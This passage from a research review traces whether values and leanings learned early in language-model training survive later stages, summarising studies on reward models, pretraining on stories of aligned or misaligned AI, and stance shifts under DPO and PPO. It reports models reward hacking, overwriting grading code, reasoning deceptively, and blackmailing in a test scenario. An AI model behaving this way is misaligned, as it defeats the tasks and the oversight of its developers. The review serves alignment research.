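| Cosine curve to zero | 61% | 32% |

Even with a decaying rate, the gap should fall from 50% to about 30% over the rest of the run. A gap that goes flat after a third of the run probably has another cause as well. For example, the comparisons that would correct the rest may be so rare that the gap shrinks too slowly to see.

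A regulariser is the likeliest suspect in one striking case. Christian and colleagues also scored Llama-based and Gemma-based models that Yang and colleagues had trained on a mixture of 632,000 comparisons and then on Skywork, and found a large gap. Yang and colleagues' method keeps the base model's ability to write text by minimising

(1 − α) × reward loss + α × text-generation loss

The regulariser may also preserve the base model's values, but only a matching run without it (α = 0) would show this. Removing it could make the reward model less accurate on unfamiliar data. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments with 400,000 comparisons, the regulariser raised accuracy on an unfamiliar test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 73.4% to 79.8%.

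### Honesty and kindness during preference training

A similar pattern appears in language models trained on preferences. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, gave models situations in which, for example, someone asks an expert how their cake tasted. The model is given the expert's real opinion, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight replies. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight the model put on being informative, on making the listener feel good and on how the speaker comes across.

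They started from Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and trained each on two feedback datasets, using either DPO or PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Training on UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, led to more weight on being informative than training on a dataset focused on helpfulness and harmlessness. But with either dataset, Qwen put more weight on being informative than Llama did, and the two models' profiles did not converge. Christian and colleagues describe the gap as narrowing without closing, as it also did in their own runs.

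One exception was the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project, which Murthy and colleagues also estimated, on a scale where 1 means only honesty. With PPO, all four combinations of model and dataset ended near 0.7, whereas with DPO, Qwen ended near 1 and Llama lower. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3 and is one of the ten that Christian and colleagues tested. The four models may therefore have converged on ArmoRM's preferences, including any it inherited from Llama 3.

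### When the gap closes

Even if the gap between the two models closes, both may be wrong, because they could have learned the same rater error or started with the same bias. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining several reward models reduced exploitable errors but left those that all the models shared. For example, assistants trained for helpfulness still overused formulaic answer formats. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted.

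People reasonably disagree about whether freedom matters more than love, so the right answer for agency and communion isn't clear.

The test answers should resemble the answers the system will give. Christian and colleagues' main results concern single words, but a reward model in use scores whole answers. In those, accuracy and clarity may outweigh a leaning towards agency. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in longer answers, but those answers came from an automated search for high scores rather than ordinary use. A better test would use pairs of realistic answers that are equally accurate but favour different values.

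Another limitation is that the controlled runs used models with only 2 to 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The public reward models showed the same difference at up to 27 billion parameters, but they don't show how quickly it would fade in a larger model. A developer can find out by running the test on the base models they are choosing between.

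## Compare what survives each stage of language-model training

A chat model goes through more training stages than a reward model, and each stage can weaken, keep or strengthen a leaning from the previous one. Researchers study this with a version of the two-start test for reward models, in which they give copies of one model different early data and then the same later training. The results seem contradictory at first because some early leanings outlast billions of tokens of later training, while a few hundred examples can remove others.

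### Stories about AI in the pretraining text

Tice and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The models differed only in the AI-related content of their training text. For one model, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents, such as news articles, lectures and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. In another model's documents, the AI acts badly. The researchers filtered out almost all text about AI for a third model and gave a baseline model ordinary web text.

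The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two actions to choose from. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The table below covers the 2,671 questions for which the researchers had generated matching documents. On the other 1,503, results before post-training were similar for the model trained on aligned stories, which chose the misaligned action 6% of the time, compared with 40% for the baseline.

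All the models then went through the same post-training, with two passes over 2.15 million example conversations followed by DPO on about 260,000 comparisons. Other models got their stories only in midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens of extra training. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. In the first two columns of figures, the prompt tells the model only that it is an AI. In the last column, it also tells the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

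| Documents about AI | Before post-training | After post-training | After, with the longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Aligned stories throughout | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Aligned stories in midtraining | 6% | 20% | 14% |
| Aligned stories at the very end | 1% | 14% | 9% |
| Misaligned stories throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misaligned stories in midtraining | 67% | 47% | 42% |
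| Misaligned stories at the very end | 74% | 48% | 43% |

The baseline's fall from 45% to 34% is partly due to the longer prompt. With similar prompts before and after, post-training lowered the baseline's rate only to 41%. The gap between the baseline and the model trained with aligned stories throughout shrank from 36 points to 29, so about four-fifths of the early advantage remained.

One reason is that post-training hardly addressed this behaviour. Only 5 to 7% of the example conversations concerned safety, and those were mostly about toxic or dangerous requests, not deception or seeking power. By contrast, post-training removed most of the stories' effect on the models' scores for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, perhaps because ordinary example conversations show the model a personality in nearly every answer.

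The size of the effect should be interpreted cautiously. Training each model took about 20,000 GPU hours, so the researchers trained only one per condition and could not measure how much the results vary by chance. The questions also closely resemble the documents. Tice and colleagues copied the post-training recipe of Olmo 3 7B, except for its reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 7B was not trained on these stories, yet it chose the misaligned action 14% of the time with the shorter prompt, so other differences in training can evidently close most of the same gap.

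### Bad stories that left a model better

Early leanings did not simply persist. The model with misaligned stories throughout started out worse than the baseline but ended up considerably better, at 27% against 41%. The models that got misaligned stories late stayed worse than the baseline, but the gap shrank from 22 and 29 points to 6 or 7.

Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that sees a lot of bad behaviour early represents it more distinctly, which makes it easier for post-training to target. That would explain why the misaligned stories helped only when they ran through all of pretraining. But this model's misalignment had already dropped sharply in the first 8 billion tokens of midtraining, before any post-training and while it was still getting misaligned stories. The researchers found no obvious mistake in their set-up that would explain this. They trained only one model per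 condition, so chance is still a possible explanation.

Post-training removed about three-quarters of the excess misalignment from the late misaligned stories, but less than half of the improvement from the late aligned ones. This makes sense if post-training pushes models towards good behaviour in general, even when its examples are about something else. A harmful leaning and a helpful one of the same size may therefore not last equally well.

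The timing results are harder to interpret because the models that got stories throughout training also got more of them, 5.5 billion tokens against 500 million for the models that got them only at the end. Before post-training, the late stories had the largest effect despite the smaller amount. After post-training, aligned stories given throughout had kept 80% of their advantage, while late ones had kept 54 to 61%. Either early exposure or the larger amount could explain the difference. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reviews other evidence that timing matters, including a finding that directions for personality traits in a model's internal activity appear early and persist through training. It suggests a resemblance to critical periods in vision, but testing that would require the same number of tokens early and late.

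### How far from the documents a leaning reaches

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond and colleagues, March 2026) repeated the experiment on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents that Tice and colleagues had published (about 340 million tokens), a second on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. They left out safety training because it could have hidden or enlarged the effect of the documents.

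On questions that matched the documents, the model trained on aligned documents did best of the three and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the earlier experiment, and smaller still on questions from an AI safety textbook, which matched the documents a little less closely.

The two kinds of document led to similar scores on five of seven chat tests. On the other two, the model trained on aligned documents did better in a scenario that tempts it to blackmail someone, while the model trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On agent tests, which included tests for secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

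OpenAI describes the effects as tending to disappear after reasoning training. But the differences on the closest questions persisted after that training, and the scores on those questions changed little during reinforcement learning for two of the three models. The documents may instead have taught a narrow lesson about a certain kind of scenario and never affected chat or agent behaviour much, which would fit the results at least as well. Testing between these explanations would require running the chat and agent tests on copies that had learned to follow instructions but had little other post-training.

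Models trained on either set of documents had chat scores as good as or better than those of the model trained without any. OpenAI tentatively suggests that training on stories about alignment failures, however they end, makes the subject more salient to the model, so it learns good behaviour faster in later training. This would also fit the surprising result from including misaligned stories throughout pretraining.

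The two experiments differ in other ways too. OpenAI's models reasoned before answering and got fewer synthetic tokens. The researchers acknowledge that 340 million tokens may not have been enough. So the results on distant tests don't rule out broad effects from early data.

Newer work makes that conclusion look even less likely. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), the year's evidence on how well midtraining effects survive is mixed. In one study it cites, training on synthetic documents about a constitution (a written set of principles for the model) improved behaviour on held-out agent tests, and the improvement could last through reinforcement learning. In another, constitutional midtraining helped in several settings but had weaker effects when models had to resist active pressure after supervised fine-tuning. Documents that explain general principles may generalise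 more widely than stories about particular dilemmas, but these studies differ in too many respects to establish that.

### Fine-tuning on answers that show the trait

Early biases fade much more when later training addresses them. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), continued the pretraining of several Anthropic models on documents about reward hacking, which is getting a high reward in a way that defeats the task's purpose. The documents discussed the behaviour but never demonstrated it. One set (150 million tokens) described Claude, Anthropic's assistant, as prone to reward hacking, while another (92 million tokens) described it as never doing so.

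For Haiku, a small Claude model, the first set of documents raised the rate of reward hacking on a range of tasks from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the second lowered it to 2.9%. The researchers then gave the models a little reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of their answers. After that, the model trained on the first set tried to overwrite its grading code in 0.09% of programming tasks, compared with 0.02% for a model without the documents.

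More realistic post-training removed the worst effects. Attempts to overwrite the grading code fell to about zero after either supervised learning or reinforcement learning for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The increase in deceptive behaviour also disappeared, except in one version of reinforcement learning, where deceptive reasoning stayed at 1.5%, compared with 0.1% without the documents. Subtler habits, such as agreeing with a user's politics, persisted in a much weaker form.

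These remaining effects were larger and more common after reinforcement learning than after supervised learning. Hu and colleagues think this is probably because supervised learning trains the model on answers from elsewhere, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers. They tested the two methods separately and expect that using one after the other, as developers usually do, would remove more of these effects.

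Bhatia and colleagues measured how quickly supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can change a model's stances. They used Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and asked each one 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. Another language model judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

They fine-tuned the models on one of two popular datasets, neither designed to teach political views. In WildChat, a set of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, about 72% of the relevant examples were neutral, often because the model declined to give an opinion. In Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, 67% were supportive. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model became 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration after training on WildChat, and got close to its peak within the first 9% of the run. After training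 on Alpaca, it became 15 points more supportive and hardly more neutral.

The same pretrained model took on quite different stances from two datasets because both contained answers that expressed a stance. Bhatia and colleagues did not measure how much of the pretrained stance remained, and their results don't rule out that some did.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) seems to matter a lot in much larger models as well. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Engels, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied only the SFT stage to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the production versions, which had all of Google's post-training. The two behaved very similarly on tests of alignment dilemmas, harmful requests and cheating on a programming task, and on 50,000 real user prompts. The researchers warn against applying this finding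 to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

Despite this result, reinforcement learning could still affect safety indirectly, through the SFT data. Another model often writes the example answers for SFT, and reinforcement learning may already have shaped that teacher model. The new model can then pick up the teacher's habits without any reinforcement learning of its own.

### Replacing examples works better than deleting them

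A follow-up by the same Google DeepMind team shows how much the teacher can matter. The researchers studied three odd traits of Gemini 3 Flash: it sometimes expressed doubt that the year was 2026, it used blackmail in a contrived scenario, and it expressed negative emotion when repeatedly told it was wrong.

When the pretrained model was trained on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, it had the first two traits. Those traits did not persist when it was trained on Olmo's original answers to the same prompts. Pretraining had therefore not fixed either trait, and 10,000 examples were enough to determine whether they appeared.

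The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on just 540 prompts that had led to role-play removed the blackmail, and replacing Olmo's answers with Gemini's on the same prompts brought it back. Swapping answers on 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date had the same effect on the confusion about dates. But deleting these prompts from the Gemini data changed almost nothing.

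The other Gemini answers apparently contained enough related behaviour to make up for the filtered examples. This suggests that a developer who wants to remove a leaning should add examples of what the model should do instead. If the developer only filters out the bad examples, the model falls back on whatever else it has learned.

Unlike the other two traits, negative emotion depended more on the prompts than on the teacher, and Gemini still showed significantly more of it than Olmo after both had trained on Olmo's data. The researchers think the pretrained models may differ. If so, this bias persisted because the later examples gave too little guidance on how to respond to repeated criticism.

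### Preference data with and without a disagreement about values

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues trained their models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They describe the changes in stance as minimal, and most were, but with UltraFeedback, support for climate action rose 27 points under SimPO, the method without a reference policy, and 20 points under PPO. Both increases are larger than the shift towards supporting immigration that Alpaca had caused.

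The researchers think the changes are small because the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets mostly take the same stance and differ in style. To test this, they created a new dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer in favour of a position and one against it. They trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows the change in the preferred stance for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, in percentage points.

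| SFT data | Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Immigration, support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| WildChat | Immigration, oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| WildChat | Abortion, support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| WildChat | Abortion, oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Alpaca | Immigration, support | +7 | +28 | +6 |
| Alpaca | Immigration, oppose | +37 | +26 | −2 |
| Alpaca | Abortion, support | +11 | +41 | +14 |
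| Alpaca | Abortion, oppose | +35 | +68 | +7 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens a stance the model already has but moves it only part of the way towards one it lacks. The abortion results don't fit that conclusion well, because DPO raised opposition by 90 points from a starting level that can't have been above 10%. (In their main text, they describe the 46-point change on immigration as a rise in support, but their full results show a rise in opposition.)

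They also conclude that PPO largely preserves the stances from SFT, which they attribute to the KL penalty. That holds for the models that started from WildChat, but after Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 37 points and to abortion by 35. PPO probably had different effects because it can only reward answers the model gives. After WildChat, at least 86% of the model's stance on abortion was neutral, so it rarely produced an opposing answer. After Alpaca, at least 17% was already opposed, so PPO had opposing answers to reinforce. However, the paper prints exactly the same Alpaca changes for Qwen 3 4B, so one of the two sets is almost certainly a copying error, and the figures are evidence about only one model.

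The comparison between methods used the usual settings for each, so DPO's learning rate was 20 times higher than PPO's or SimPO's. Some of DPO's larger effect may come from its larger steps.

The paper's advice on β is also confusing. In its DPO formula, which is the one given earlier, a smaller β lets the ideal policy move further from the reference policy. But the text says that a smaller β keeps the model closer to the reference, and that experiments confirm this. Both could be true, because the first DPO updates are proportional to β, so a short run with a small β might not move the model far. For a long run, the formula is the better guide to choosing β.

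### Reinforcement learning selects among pretrained patterns

*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) followed patterns from pretraining through reinforcement learning. The patterns were formats for solving mathematics problems rather than values, but a program can recognise formats reliably, so changes in them are easy to measure. The researchers pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on known mixtures of datasets. Two of the datasets had solutions written as code, each in its own style, and another had solutions in ordinary language. The researchers then rewarded the models for correct answers to school mathematics problems.

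Within the first pass over the problems, the models usually came to use one format almost exclusively, though not always the one they had used most at the start. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the style of a dataset called OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in that of another, TinyGSM. It ended up using the TinyGSM style, which was more often correct. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the new model began with similar shares, and its TinyGSM-style solutions were still more accurate. But it ended up using the OpenMathInstruct1 style, and its final accuracy was lower.

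The second run shows that a real network, unlike the toy model of policy-gradient training, can settle on the worse option for the rest of training. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode but found that most runs settled on the most accurate format.

The format that became dominant varied with model size. A model with 1 billion parameters ended up producing mostly solutions in ordinary language, although that was its least common format at the start, while a small model trained on the same data ended up producing mostly TinyGSM solutions. A larger KL penalty preserved some answers in a second format with about the same accuracy. So a pattern's starting share is a poor predictor of whether it will survive. Better predictors are how much reward the pattern receives and how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point.

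OpenAI's results also show that reinforcement learning can change values that nobody is rewarding. Scores on six of the seven chat tests improved during training on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety examples. It is therefore hard to say in advance that a stage of training won't affect a trait.

### Does the original leaning come back?

Even a bias that later training has overridden may return. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that it tends to, and calls this elasticity. The paper's theory treats a language model as a program that compresses all its training data, and compares the datasets to springs, with larger datasets as stiffer springs. If a model has 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, a little new data will worsen its compression of the alignment data about 1,000 times as fast as its compression of the pretraining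 data. On this view, any disturbance pushes a model back towards what it learned in pretraining.

In their main experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers to risky questions, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models with more good examples started out better, but they got worse faster and ended up worse than those with fewer. The decline slowed after the initial drop. The drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

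A decline is not surprising, since the second dataset taught the opposite behaviour. More interestingly, extra good examples led to a worse final result, which ordinary forgetting wouldn't explain. The theory is less convincing because it assumes that a model fits all its data at once. Real models are trained on data in sequence, and the order clearly matters. For example, 500 million tokens of misaligned stories at the end of training raised misaligned choices from 45% to 74%, while 11 times as many spread through training raised them only to 51%.

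The researchers also compared how hard it is to train a model forwards, towards answers from a later point in fine-tuning, and backwards, towards answers from an earlier one. The loss was lower going backwards in every case. In one comparison, for Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, it was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards, but on another dataset the losses were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721. The two losses were measured on different texts, so some of the difference may be because the earlier answers were easier to predict.

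Tice and colleagues tested whether leanings from pretraining return under further training that doesn't oppose them. They fine-tuned their finished models on another 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions. Misalignment stayed near its post-training level and did not return to its pretraining level. Reversion may require new data that conflicts with what post-training taught. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) supports this, finding that the examples most at odds with an aligned model's predictions do the most to trigger reversion.

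An experiment by Hu and colleagues is more worrying because it revealed an effect of the early documents that a test after helpfulness training had missed. They took models trained on the documents about reward hacking and trained them to be helpful, after which all of them showed very little reward-seeking. They then trained the models in a simple environment that rewarded hacking. All of them learned to hack more, but those trained on documents stating that Claude often hacks reasoned substantially more about how to get reward.

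### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments by what the later training covered, how similar the test was to the early data, and the amount of later training.

| Early leaning | Did later training address it? | Was the test close to the early data? | Amount of later training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned stories, 6.9-billion-parameter model | Hardly | Yes | About 4 billion tokens, then DPO | About four-fifths of the advantage |
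| Aligned or misaligned stories, reasoning model | Not directly | Yes | SFT and reinforcement learning | A smaller difference |
| The same | Not directly | No | The same | No consistent difference |
| Documents in favour of reward hacking | Partly | Fairly | Realistic SFT or reinforcement learning | Weak traces of the subtler habits |
| Stances from SFT | No, with standard comparisons | Yes | About 61,000 comparisons, three passes | Most of the stance |
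| The same | Yes, with opposing answers | Yes | About 9,500 comparisons | Little in some DPO runs, most in many others |

Whether a leaning persists depends more on whether later training addressed it than on how long that training ran. Training on the 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions did not change misalignment, but training on new answers to 540 prompts removed Gemini's blackmail behavior. The clearest case is the stance experiments, where fewer than 10,000 comparisons between opposing views moved stances much further under DPO than six times as many ordinary comparisons did.

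The results from Tice and colleagues and from OpenAI seem to conflict mostly because their tests differed in how closely they resembled the early training data. Both found a lasting difference on questions similar to the early documents. Only OpenAI tested realistic chat and agent tasks, where the difference had disappeared or never existed. Developers should therefore be careful with reports that an early intervention "persists" if the only evidence is a test built from the same material. However, a test very different from the early data might miss a bias that would matter in situations closer to that data.

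The length of later training is the hardest of these to judge, because none of these experiments varied it while holding the early data, the later examples and the tests fixed. Tice and colleagues' models had no reinforcement learning, and frontier developers now use a lot of it, so the survival of four-fifths of an advantage may not carry over to frontier models. But training that is unrelated to the leaning might leave it in place, however long it runs.

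A better experiment would extend the two-start test by giving each model two versions of post-training, one with examples that address the leaning and one without. Researchers would test both models on questions close to the early data and on realistic tasks, then briefly reward the old behaviour in both. If one model picks it up faster, some of the original leaning is still there, even if every earlier test found no difference.
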